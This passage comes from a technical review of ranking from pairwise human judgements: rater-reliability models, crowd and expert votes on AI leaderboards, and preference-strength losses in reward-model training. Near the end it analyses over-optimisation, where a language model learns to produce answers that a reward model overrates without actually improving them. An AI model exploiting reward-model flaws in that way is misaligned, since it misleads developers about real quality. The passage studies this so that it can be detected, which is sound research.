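| 10 | 0.340 | 0.354 | 0.376 |

The gain over the plain fit ranges from 0.013 to 0.036 and, unlike the gain on countries, doesn't vanish at any setting. It is much less clear which rater model is better. The heterogeneous model's best result beats Crowd-BT's best by 0.003, while changing the penalty alone changes Crowd-BT's result by 0.025. Choosing the best penalty for each method also required the reference reading levels. As Jin and colleagues note, an analyst without known answers has no standard for tuning the penalty.

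Shejole and colleagues tested eight methods on a slightly smaller version of this dataset, with 472 texts and 11,763 comparisons. They also used 250,249 judgements in which 4,091 people chose the older-looking of two faces. For the 9,150 photographs, they used the actual age of the person shown as the reference.

| Method | Faces: pairs in the right order | Faces: tau | Texts: pairs in the right order | Texts: tau |
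|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality | 78.04% | 0.5582 | 65.22% | 0.2892 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 0.5754 | 68.04% | 0.3407 |
| BARP | 79.08% | 0.5769 | 68.19% | 0.3435 |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 0.5785 | 69.47% | 0.3676 |
| Heterogeneous Thurstone | 79.17% | 0.5786 | 69.30% | 0.3643 |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 0.5787 | 70.02% | 0.3779 |
| Heterogeneous Bradley-Terry | 79.20% | 0.5793 | 69.53% | 0.3688 |
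| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 0.5795 | 69.59% | 0.3698 |

Rank Centrality ranks items with a random walk that follows the results of comparisons. BARP allows for raters who favour a particular group of items, and the heterogeneous Thurstone model replaces the logistic curve with a normal one.

BoRaEM came first on faces, but it beat the plain fit by only 0.2 percentage points. One likely reason is that the dataset's creators had already used test pairs with large age differences to remove careless raters. On texts, where Shejole and colleagues know of no such screening, the models of rater reliability gained between 1.3 and 2.0 points. Crowd-BT did best on texts, whereas Jin and colleagues had found the heterogeneous model slightly ahead on almost the same data. Both studies found that modelling raters helps somewhat on this task.

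Shejole and colleagues tested the methods with worse raters by adding simulated ones to the face data. Some clicked at random, some always chose the same side, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. Even when these raters made up as much as 44% of the total, BoRaEM and the two heterogeneous models still did best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT. The plain fit became much less accurate. This supports using rater models to protect against spam, but it doesn't test the harder problem of raters who share a mistaken belief.

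### Why the agreement is low

Every method has a tau below 0.4 on the texts. Shejole and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset and the subjectivity of reading difficulty. Dataset size is a weak explanation, since each text appears in about 50 comparisons, close to the 55 or so for each face. Subjectivity is a more likely cause. A text with a low reading level can seem hard because its subject is unfamiliar, and people with different backgrounds will disagree about it.

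Faces have a similar limit, because a photograph shows how old someone looks and the reference records how old they are. If a woman of 50 looks 40 to everyone, the raters will place her too low however carefully they judge, and better weights can't correct this. The plain fit has a weighted accuracy of 87%, against 79% when every pair counts equally, so most of the errors seem to involve people of similar age.

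A low tau can mean that the raters judged poorly, that the fit is poor, or that the reference measures something slightly different from what the raters judged. Comparing two methods on the same judgements partly avoids this problem, because the same raters and reference limit both. A difference between their tau values is informative even if neither is close to 1.

### Correcting a program with human judgements

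Human comparisons can also improve a computer program's scores. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first ranks the items from human judgements, using a model that estimates each rater's reliability. It then changes the program's scores as little as possible so that none of them contradicts the human ranking. If raters rank three items P, Q, R from lowest to highest, and the program scores them 4, 7 and 5, the scores for Q and R are in the wrong order. The method replaces both with their average, 6.

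Xie and colleagues tried this on the reading dataset in a partly simulated test. The table shows Kendall's tau between the known reading levels and the rankings produced by three methods from human judgements. The last row is for the most accurate of three versions of the heterogeneous model.

| Ranking method for the judgements | Raters alone | Program alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.340 | 0.399 | 0.373 |
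| Crowd-BT | 0.354 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Heterogeneous model | 0.375 | 0.399 | 0.410 |

Adding human judgements made the program's ranking worse with the plain fit and improved it by only 0.011 with the heterogeneous model. The first column is more useful for judging rater weights, and its gain of 0.035 is close to what Jin and colleagues found. The other two columns are less independent than they look, because Xie and colleagues trained the program on some of the true reading levels, with noise added.

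When the raters ordered a pair, the combined ranking either keeps their order or ties the pair, as with Q and R. All of its gain over the raters alone therefore comes from ties where the program disagreed with them, and the footnote to the results confirms that ties account for the difference. The gain shows that the raters were less accurate than usual on those pairs, but it doesn't show that the method found the right order for them.

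In a second test, 300 people compared 30 images by the number of dots in them, giving 8,700 comparisons. The program counted dots in deliberately degraded copies of the images. The raters alone and the program alone each had a tau of 0.922, which for the raters means 17 of 435 pairs in the wrong order. Combining the two gave 0.943. An existing method reached 0.940, a difference smaller than reversing a single pair would make. Xie and colleagues also found that, for every type of image damage they tried, correcting the program with people's rankings worked better than correcting it with people's numerical estimates.

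They prove that their method brings the program's scores closer to the truth whenever the human ranking is completely right. That condition is far from met on the texts, where the raters got roughly three in ten pairs wrong, so the empirical results are better evidence than the theorem for data like these.

### Comparative judgement in schools

Many qualities cannot be measured directly, so expert opinion is often the best available reference for checking a ranking. Essay quality is one example. In comparative judgement, teachers compare essays in pairs, and analysts can check the resulting ranking against ordinary marks for the same essays.

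Marks contain errors too, and this limits how closely any ranking can match them. Suppose the comparison scores and the marks each correlate at 0.85 with the true quality of the essays, and their errors are independent. They will then correlate at only 0.72, so a correlation of about 0.7 is compatible with both methods being good. A higher correlation can even be a bad sign if the same teachers did both the marking and the comparisons, because their tastes, such as a preference for neat handwriting, would affect both results.

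Comparative judgement also has a standard way of finding inconsistent judges. For each teacher, the analyst compares the errors that the fitted scores imply with the number expected by chance:

misfit = sum of (y − P)² / sum of P(1 − P)

where y is 1 if the teacher chose a given essay and 0 otherwise, and P is the chance that the fit gave to that choice. A teacher who judges as the model predicts has a value near 1. Suppose a teacher compares 20 pairs in which the stronger essay has an 80% chance of winning. If the teacher chooses it 16 times, the misfit is exactly 1. If the teacher chooses it 12 times, the misfit is 5.6/3.2 = 1.75.

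About 3% of careful teachers would score 1.75 or more on these pairs by chance, so an analyst checking 100 careful teachers should expect to flag about three wrongly. The score also measures disagreement with colleagues, so it has the same weakness as reputations based on agreement. A flagged teacher might be the only one who noticed that several essays were copied. Rereading some of the disputed pairs is a better response than automatically removing the teacher's judgements.

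### Crowds and experts on AI answers

Chiang and colleagues (2024) made an early check of Chatbot Arena's ordinary voters against experts. They had graduate students judge a sample of the site's comparisons again, using a search engine to check facts. Voters agreed with these experts 72% to 83% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The gap arose mainly because voters missed factual errors.

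These figures describe individual judgements, and a high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee the same ranking. Suppose experts prefer model B to model A in 55 of 100 comparisons. The crowd agrees with them on 90, but in the other ten it misses a mistake in A's answer and chooses A, so A wins 55 to 45. Random disagreements would mostly cancel out, but these all favour A. A study of crowds and experts should therefore report both rankings as well as the rate of agreement. The models behind these figures are also several generations old, and factual errors may have become harder for a casual reader to notice.

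SciArena asks people with relevant training to vote. Zhao and colleagues began with 102 researchers from the natural sciences, engineering, healthcare, and the humanities and social sciences. Researchers should make fewer errors due to ignorance, but their votes still record which answer they preferred and don't establish that its claims are true or that its citations support them.

Zhao and colleagues then used the votes to test AI judges. The best judge, OpenAI's model o3, agreed with the researchers on 65.1% of comparisons. How good this is depends on how often researchers agree with one another. If 82% of researchers preferred the same answer in every pair, two of them would agree about 70% of the time, and a judge that always chose the majority's answer would match 82% of individual votes. If only 65% preferred the same answer, 65.1% would be about the best a judge could do.

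### When the reference is another set of votes

If two leaderboards have similar voters, agreement between them is weak evidence of quality, even though they are easy to compare because they rank many of the same AI models and their scores are public. Suppose each model's score on either leaderboard is the sum of its true quality, its appeal to tastes that voters on both leaderboards share, and noise. If these are all independent, with a variance of 1 for quality, 1 for appeal and 0.2 for the noise on each leaderboard, the two leaderboards will correlate at 0.91, but each will correlate with true quality at only 0.67.

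An adjustment can also make two such leaderboards agree more while making both of them worse. If giving more weight to some raters strengthens the preference for appealing answers, the adjusted ranking moves closer to the other site's ranking and further from the measure of quality.

Zhao and colleagues try to reduce the influence of one shared taste directly. They tell the AI models to answer in plain text, and use another model to make the formatting consistent. They also fit a version of the Bradley-Terry model that includes features of style, such as the length of an answer:

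P(i beats j) = L((s_i − s_j) + g × (difference in style))

where L is the logistic curve and g measures how much the feature affects voters. The fit then estimates how the models would compare if their styles were equal. It can correct only for features that the analyst has recorded, however. It also can't determine whether voters were wrong to prefer a longer answer, which might contain more useful information. Only an outside measure of accuracy or usefulness can settle that.

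A reference can have the same weakness even when a study calls it the ground truth. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) tested how well 12 AI models judge arguments. The reference was Bradley-Terry rankings from 13,952 crowd comparisons of 1,271 arguments. Only one person judged each pair, so the dataset provides no figure for agreement between raters. For quality control, workers needed an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks.

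The best model's scores correlated with the crowd's at between 0.33 and 0.48, depending on the measure of correlation. Some of the shortfall from 1 must come from noise in the crowd's scores, since each argument appears in only about 22 comparisons. But if the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 on the raw scale, a perfect judge would still have an ordinary correlation of about 0.9 with the crowd's estimates, so noise would explain only a small part of the shortfall. The rest could come from the AI model's mistakes, the crowd's mistakes or different ideas of a good argument, and the crowd's ranking alone doesn't show which.

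### Rankings that depend on a few votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that removing a few votes can change which AI model comes first, even on a leaderboard with a very large number of votes. They searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, which is a much stricter test than removing votes at random.

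A simple case with two models shows how this can happen. Suppose A has 2,501 wins against B, and B has 2,499 against A. Removing three of A's wins, or 0.06% of the votes, puts B first. This reflects how close the models are more than the quality of the votes. A's lead of two wins has a standard error of 71, so the ordinary confidence interval already shows that either model could be better. If A had won 2,600 to 2,400, its lead would be 2.8 standard errors, and putting B first would require removing 201 of A's wins, or 4% of all votes.

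With many models, a vote can also affect two close contenders indirectly, by changing the score of an opponent they share. Xu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the comparisons contain a long cycle through all the items, and any item can become the winner if some of its losses are removed. This is mathematically possible, but they don't claim it happens on AI leaderboards. Collecting comparisons so that shorter cycles fill in any long ones prevents it.

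The number of votes needed to change the leader is still worth publishing, since it measures how easily someone could manipulate the result. If removing three votes changes the leader, adding a few false ones would too. When the number is small, adjusting rater weights can also change the leader. In the close contest above, reducing one rater's weight from 1 to 0.5 could change the winner if that rater had voted for A six times and never for B. A change of leader after such an adjustment is therefore not evidence that the adjustment improved the ranking.

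### A test for each adjustment

Each of the three adjustments claims to correct a particular kind of error, so each needs a reference on which that error would show.

| Adjustment | Suitable reference | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Age of judgement | A measurement of the current items, taken after the last judgement | Better agreement, mainly for items that have changed |
| Preference strength | Pairs with a known size of difference | Stronger answers for larger differences, and a better ranking for the same rater time |
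| Rater reliability | Known answers that played no part in setting the weights | Better agreement on those answers |

**Age.** An analyst can check whether a half-life suits the voters by using the weighted ranking to predict later votes, but later voters can share the earlier ones' mistakes. For AI models, the analyst could also give the current version of every model a fixed set of questions with known answers, then check whether the ranking with recency weighting matches the results better than the plain ranking. Models that haven't changed serve as a control. Discounting their old judgements only discards data, so if their positions become more accurate by as much as those of the changed models, the improvement probably doesn't come from discounting outdated judgements. Factual questions test only factual accuracy, so the raters should judge accuracy too.

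The dot images are well suited to testing preference strength, because the difference between two images is known exactly. For written answers, the analyst can create known differences by planting one, three or five factual errors in copies of the same good answer. If raters call the difference strong more often when there are five errors than when there is one, their strength ratings contain information about quality. To test whether that information also improves the ranking, the analyst can run the equal-time experiment with binary and graded questions and compare each group's ranking with the true number of errors instead of a third group's choices.

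**Rater reliability.** The known answers used to set the weights must be separate from those used to test them. With the country data, an analyst could estimate each person's reliability from questions about eight of the countries and test the ranking of the other seven. Splitting the questions at random would be a weaker test, because someone who wrongly believes that Japan has more people than Nigeria would bring that belief to the questions in both halves. But seven test countries form only 21 pairs, so detecting a small gain would require a longer list of countries.

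All three tests require the analyst to fix the settings, including the half-life, any cap on strength, the penalty in the fit and the measure of success, before looking at the reference. The analyst can choose them with held-out judgements or a separate set of items. Otherwise, chance differences can be mistaken for improvements. Suppose the eight combinations of adjustments are equally good, and each one's tau has an independent random error of 0.02. The best of the eight will then appear about 0.028 better than average, which is as large as most of the gains from rater models on the reading data. In practice the false gain would be smaller, because all eight combinations use the same judgements and their errors would be correlated.

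The uncertainty of the difference in tau matters as much as its size, and can be measured by resampling raters. Repeating the test on other sets of items shows whether the gain depends on a few unusual items. The two-pair gain on countries would not be convincing by itself, even after resampling, but a similar gain across twenty sets of 15 items would be.

The known-answer studies so far, on countries, faces, texts and dots, all concern differences between raters, and none weights judgements by date or strength of preference. For human preferences between AI answers, neither of these two adjustments appears to have a published test against an independent measure of quality. The closest evidence on recency weighting comes from predicting later votes, and the closest evidence on strength comes from sport and from AI judges calibrated to human votes.

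The evidence for weighting raters by reliability is stronger, but it comes mainly from questions with a correct answer. Liu and colleagues tested am-ELO on votes about AI models, measuring how well it predicted the votes and how little it was affected by simulated bad raters. Neither test can show whether the raters it gives more weight are the ones who recognise the better answer.

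## Preference strength in reward-model training

A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, the score for an answer. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a rater chose one and rejected the other. Unlike a table of item scores, it can score answers that nobody has judged. This matters because the language model being trained writes new answers throughout its training.

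Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, derives the standard loss from the Bradley-Terry model:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r is the score the network gives an answer, and σ is the logistic curve, written L in earlier formulas. Reducing this loss is the same as raising the likelihood in an ordinary fit. But the network scores all answers with the same weights, so training on one judgement also changes the scores of similar answers.

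### Why the size of a score gap matters

The developer then uses the scores in reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model of that name, the quantity to maximise is

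average score − β × divergence from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, the best possible trade-off multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. Suppose β is 0.5 and the two answers start out equally likely. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer ends up with 88% of their combined probability. With a gap of 3, it gets 99.8%. The order is the same in both cases, but in the second the model has almost stopped producing the other answer.

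Gaps between rewards also affect individual training steps. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) used the REINFORCE algorithm, generating four answers to each prompt and comparing each answer's reward with the average of the other three. If the rewards are 4, 1, 0 and −1, the second answer's reward equals the average of the others, so the step does not reinforce it. If the top reward is 1.5 instead of 4, the second answer's reward is 0.83 above the others' average and that answer becomes more likely, although the order hasn't changed.

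Some training methods use only the order of the reward model's scores. In rejection sampling, the developer generates many answers to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the language model to imitate it. A loss that widens the gaps between scores without changing their order therefore makes no difference to rejection sampling, the only method Meta used for the early versions of its Llama 2 chat model.

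### Losses that use strength

A margin term m, larger for stronger preferences, changes the loss to

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which measures how hard training pushes to widen the gap:

push = 1 − σ(gap − m)

At a gap of 1, the push is 0.27 with m = 0, 0.50 with m = 1 and 0.88 with m = 3. The network already ranks the two answers correctly, but a larger margin increases the push to widen the gap. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a version with an extra coefficient that scales all the margins.

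A scaled loss instead multiplies the whole plain loss by the strength, like the strength weights in an item ranking. With a strength of 3 and a gap of 1, its push is 0.81, close to that of a margin of 3, but at other gaps the two behave very differently:

| Score gap | Plain loss | Margin of 3 | Loss scaled by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (wrong order) | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
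| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Scaling the loss by preference strength concentrates training on strong preferences that the network gets wrong. A margin term adds little for those pairs, but it keeps widening the score gap in pairs that the network already ranks correctly.

Adding a margin term also means that score gaps no longer match the probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose many raters judge the same pair, 75% of them prefer A, and all of them call their preference strong. The plain and scaled losses are both minimized at a score gap of 1.10, which corresponds to a 75% probability that a rater prefers A. With a margin of 3, the loss is minimized at a gap of 3.70, which the Bradley-Terry model would convert to a probability of 98%.

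Soft targets work like the fractional outcomes used for ranking items. The developer assigns each level of strength a probability p, such as 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest, and the push becomes p − σ(gap). The push reaches zero at a gap of 2.94 for p = 0.95 and 0.62 for p = 0.65. At a gap of 1, training therefore widens the gap for the strongest preferences and narrows it for the weakest.

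An ordered loss uses the ordered-category model and learns the thresholds between "slight", "clear" and "strong" together with the network. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that if the network can place every training pair in its correct category, scaling up all scores and thresholds together always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. An unbeaten item in a ranking has no finite best score for the same reason. Afsharrad and colleagues fix the problem by penalising large thresholds.

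Regression uses ratings of single answers. Wang and colleagues trained one of their models to predict a helpfulness rating from 0 to 4 by minimising the squared error. Its scores are meaningful on their own, since 4 means a perfectly helpful answer. Scores from models trained with pairwise losses make sense only relative to other answers to the same prompt, and those of the best pairwise model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. However, ratings can miss small differences. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters who compared them directly still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

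### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Evidence from before 2025 is now mostly of historical interest, but it explains why developers first adopted margin terms and why some dropped them. For Llama 2, Meta's raters recorded their preferences on a four-level scale, and the developers compared two sets of margins with a loss that had no margin. The table shows how often the helpfulness reward model scored the answer raters chose above the one they rejected.

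| Rater's verdict | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Accuracy improves by at most 1.6 points for the clearest preferences and by half a point overall. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of 14 weekly batches for testing. Even if this comparison used all 14,000 pairs, an accuracy of 62.5% would have a standard error of 0.4 points. Testing every loss on the same pairs makes the differences somewhat more precise, but half a point is still close to the sampling error.

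The developers argued that accuracy on the clearest pairs matters most for improving the chat model, which would favour the margin term. But as the chat model improved, the differences became harder to judge, and raters chose "significantly better" less often and "negligibly better" or "unsure" more often. Pairs with either of the last two ratings had a margin of 0, which leaves the plain loss, so the margin term applied to fewer pairs.

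Meta removed the term for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) briefly explains the change, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling". This is plausible because, if a network sees many judgements on similar pairs, the share of raters who prefer each answer already indicates how large the difference is, so recorded strength adds less. Meta still removed pairs with similar answers before training. If it used the raters' verdicts to find them, strength still helped determine which pairs the model was trained on.

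*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposed setting each margin from the reward model's own confidence, to avoid the cost of having raters supply it. This method adds no new information about preference strength, so any benefit would come from the shape of the loss function.

### HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang and colleagues were the first to carefully compare the plain, margin and scaled losses on the same human judgements. Three to five raters judged most pairs, choosing from seven options: three strengths of preference in each direction, and "neither response is valid". Raters could not choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for differences.

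For each pair, they averaged the three most similar judgements and rounded the result. They removed the 10% of pairs on which even those three judgements differed by more than two steps, and another 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. The recorded strength is therefore a consensus of about three people, which should be much less noisy than one rater's choice between "better" and "much better".

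The reward models were built from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each contain a better and a worse answer. One group started from Llama itself, and the other from a regression model trained on helpfulness ratings.

| Loss | Ordinary start | Start from regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

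The scaled loss scored highest in both columns, by 1.2 and 0.7 points. The regression model alone scored 93.0%, so only the scaled loss improved on its starting point. Wang and colleagues think the margin term can undo correct predictions. If raters call an answer much better and the network scores it 1 higher than the other, the margin loss is 2.13, the same as for a slight preference that the network gets wrong by 1. The scaled loss for the same correct prediction is 0.94. They also expect scaling to reduce the effect of labelling errors, which are probably more common among slight preferences.

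This is reasonable evidence for scaling, but the differences are small, and each score has a standard error of roughly half a point. For each loss, the researchers also tried three learning rates and several saved versions of the model, and reported the version that did best on RewardBench, so they used the same benchmark to choose the models and to compare them. When they removed 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench and retrained the best scaled model, its score fell from 93.7% to 93.3%, a change about as large as many of the gaps between losses.

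Cleaning the data mattered about as much as the choice of loss. Keeping the pairs on which raters disagreed most lowered the best scaled model's score by 1.0 point, and using all the judgements instead of the three most similar lowered it by another 0.4.

Next, they used the data to train language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves. An answer's implied score is

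implied score = β × ln(its probability under the new model / its probability under the starting model)

The plain, margin and scaled losses apply to these scores in the same way. The table also includes two reinforcement-learning methods, REINFORCE and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). All three tests use versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Training | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
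|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO, plain | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO, margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| DPO, scaled | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe scaled DPO as the best of the three DPO versions, but the AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 1.7 points and the 95% intervals on Arena Hard extend nearly 3 points either way, so these two tests are too imprecise to distinguish the versions. Scaled DPO's lead on MT Bench is also weak evidence, because that test has only 80 two-part questions and the researchers used it to choose which saved models to report.

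The large gain from REINFORCE shows that the reward model was useful. PPO and REINFORCE used the same reward model, which was trained with the scaled loss and whose weights were then extrapolated further in the direction that training had moved them. No run used a reward model trained with the plain loss, so the experiment can't show whether, or how much, scaling the loss by preference strength contributed to the final system.

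### The plain loss in Skywork-Reward

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, found no benefit from changing the loss. They trained a model with 27 billion parameters on about 80,000 pairs and compared eight losses on RewardBench:

| Loss | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 93.8% |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7% |
| Focal | 93.6% |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4% |
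| Hinge | 93.3% |
| Tempered log | 92.9% |
| Margin with squared error | 92.3% |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6% |

Focal losses give more weight to pairs that are difficult for the network. The hinge loss stops widening the gap once it exceeds a fixed margin, and the squared-error loss penalises any gap that differs from the margin. Both use the same margin for every pair, so the experiment tested whether wider gaps help in general, not whether strength of preference is informative. Most of the preferences also came from AI models, with a reward model labelling about 59,500 pairs and GPT-4 another 8,500.

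The top five loss functions score within half a point of one another, too close to rank with confidence. Removing about 5,000 training prompts that might overlap with the benchmark raised the score by 0.5 points, as much as the difference between first and fifth place.

In the second report, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (July 2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues focused entirely on data. They used only the plain loss, on 26 million pairs selected with a combination of human checks and AI judges. Their best model trained on those pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters.

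This shows that a reward model can be very good without any information about strength. Whether recorded strengths would have improved it is unknown, because there was no second model trained on the same pairs with strengths included. No human judged most of the 26 million pairs in the final selection, so raters could have recorded strength for only a small part of the data.

In one of the report's experiments, raters who saw only the conversation and two answers improved the average score by 0.4 points. Raters who also had written guidelines for each pair and tools such as search engines improved it by 3.2 points. The scaled loss gained about 1 point in Wang and colleagues' study, although on a different benchmark and a much larger model. If checking facts and grading the strength of a preference compete for a rater's time, checking facts looks like the better use of it.

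### Learning the thresholds

More recent research predicts preference strength. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a probabilistic reward model, in which the chance that one answer is preferred to another is the chance that its score is higher. It proves that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this model.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared their ordered losses with the margin, scaled and soft-target losses. They trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two sets of human judgements, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench. RM-Bench varies the style of the answers to see whether a reward model can judge their substance. The averages below cover all six combinations of model and dataset.

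| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft targets | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordered, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Ordered, separate thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| All-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% |

With symmetric thresholds, "A is much better" and "B is much better" require equally large score gaps. The all-threshold loss adds a penalty for each threshold that the score difference is on the wrong side of. The symmetric version had the highest average on both benchmarks and won 7 of the 12 individual comparisons, but tied for last in one of the others. Whether the margin or scaled loss did better also varied between models and datasets, so Wang and colleagues' preference for scaling doesn't hold everywhere.

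Afsharrad and colleagues left the plain loss out of their main comparison and included it only in a separate analysis of errors on RewardBench, with one model and one dataset. The model made 433 errors when trained with the plain loss and 282 with the symmetric ordered loss. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the average accuracy of 84.3% reported for the same set-up, which would imply roughly 400 to 500 errors on 2,985 tasks.

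They put more emphasis on the size of the errors. When the plain model scored the wrong answer higher, the gap averaged 3.83, compared with 0.50 for the ordered model, and they argue that this makes the ordered model safer for reinforcement learning. But the two models may use different scales. Dividing all the plain model's scores by eight would shrink its errors by about as much without changing which answers it scores higher. A fair comparison would divide each model's gaps on wrongly ranked pairs by its typical gap. This is especially important here because the penalty on thresholds also limits how widely the ordered model spreads its scores.

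The ordered model did learn something about strength. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The best result from fitting thresholds to an already trained model was 48.7% within one level. (The text of the paper gives higher figures for the ordered model on validation data, 55% and 85%.)

Shifting every training label by one level barely changed accuracy on RewardBench, which Afsharrad and colleagues present as robustness to raters who use the scale differently. If all the shifts went in the same direction, the thresholds could have moved with the labels. If the direction varied from pair to pair, the result would suggest that the exact level contributes little to accuracy.

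### Do benchmark scores predict the trained system?

Nearly all this evidence comes from benchmarks that test whether a reward model can order two answers, and higher scores on them may not lead to a better chat model. In 2023, Meta's developers expected any improvement to carry over directly to the chat model, other things being equal. Liu, Zeng and colleagues later compared 31 open reward models in their second report. RewardBench scores correlated positively with scores on other benchmarks overall, but gains from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench often brought no improvement on the others. The report also cites several studies that found weak or negative correlations between RewardBench scores and the quality of the systems that developers trained or selected with the reward models.

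Wang and colleagues' reward model led RewardBench in October 2024 with 94.1%. But in the later report's tests, it averaged 71.6% over seven benchmarks and scored 47.8% on the hardest style condition of RM-Bench, where guessing would give about 50%.

High accuracy on pairs can also hide errors that matter in use. Suppose a reward model ranks 64 answers to a prompt perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. It gets only 63 of the 2,016 pairs wrong, an accuracy of 97%, but a developer who keeps the highest-scoring answer will get the worst one. Reinforcement learning makes such errors more likely to matter because it searches for high-scoring answers, which can be unlike any in the benchmark. Liu, Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend benchmarks that test whether the reward model can find the best of many answers. These are closer to how developers use the scores, but they still don't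 measure the trained system.

In one direct comparison, Wang and colleagues ran PPO with their new reward model and with an older one that had scored 88.8% on RewardBench. The new one gave higher scores on Arena Hard (58.6 against 49.3) and AlpacaEval (43.8 against 38.2), while MT Bench scores hardly differed. This suggests that large differences in benchmark accuracy can carry over to the trained model. But the reward models also differed in their training data and underlying language model, and only the run with the new one had a second round of PPO. Replacing PPO with REINFORCE, with the same reward model, raised the Arena Hard score by another 26 points, so the training algorithm can matter more than a few points of reward-model accuracy.

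### Wider gaps and over-optimisation

Over-optimisation happens when training raises the reward model's score without making the answers better, because the language model has learned to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Wider gaps between scores can make this worse. Suppose the starting model gives an overrated answer 1% of the time, and β is again 0.5. If the reward model scores that answer 1 point above all the others, the best trade-off between score and penalty raises its probability to 7%. If a margin term has widened the gap to 3 points, the probability rises to 80%.

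If a loss widens all gaps equally, the developer can cancel the effect by raising β or by dividing the scores by their standard deviation. Meta standardised its scores for Llama 2, partly for this reason. But its margin term also changed the shape of the distribution by pushing scores towards two extremes, and larger margins did so more. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this split. Differences within each group remain small compared with the gap between the groups, so the language model gets little guidance on which of two good answers is better. Meta's developers warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes and recommended more work on calibration, but they did not report any case of the margin term causing over-optimisation.

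Over-optimisation is hard to detect with the tests that developers usually run. After REINFORCE, the average answer from Wang and colleagues' model was 27% longer, possibly because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. Length can't explain all of the model's improvement, because its score also rose substantially on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length. Scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics changed by less than a point, and the score on a coding test rose by 3 points, compared with 29 on Arena Hard. The training may therefore have changed how the model presents its answers more than how often they are right, and an AI judge with the same biases as the reward model could miss the difference.

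To test the effect of preference strength directly, researchers could train reward models on the same judgements with the plain, margin, scaled and ordered losses, and standardise their scores. They would then use each model in an otherwise identical reinforcement-learning run, repeated several times because results vary between runs. Different raters would compare the resulting systems at several points during training. If a loss causes over-optimisation, its reward model's scores will keep rising after these raters stop preferring the newer versions.

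## Judgement dates and rater reliability in reward-model training

A leaderboard collects many judgements of each item, but reward-model training data usually contains only one or two judgements of each answer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast Chatbot Arena, where 130 AI models had taken part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each, with reward-model data, where N answers typically come with about N/2 comparisons. One careless vote hardly affects an AI model's score on the Arena, but in reward-model training it may be the only judgement of an answer.

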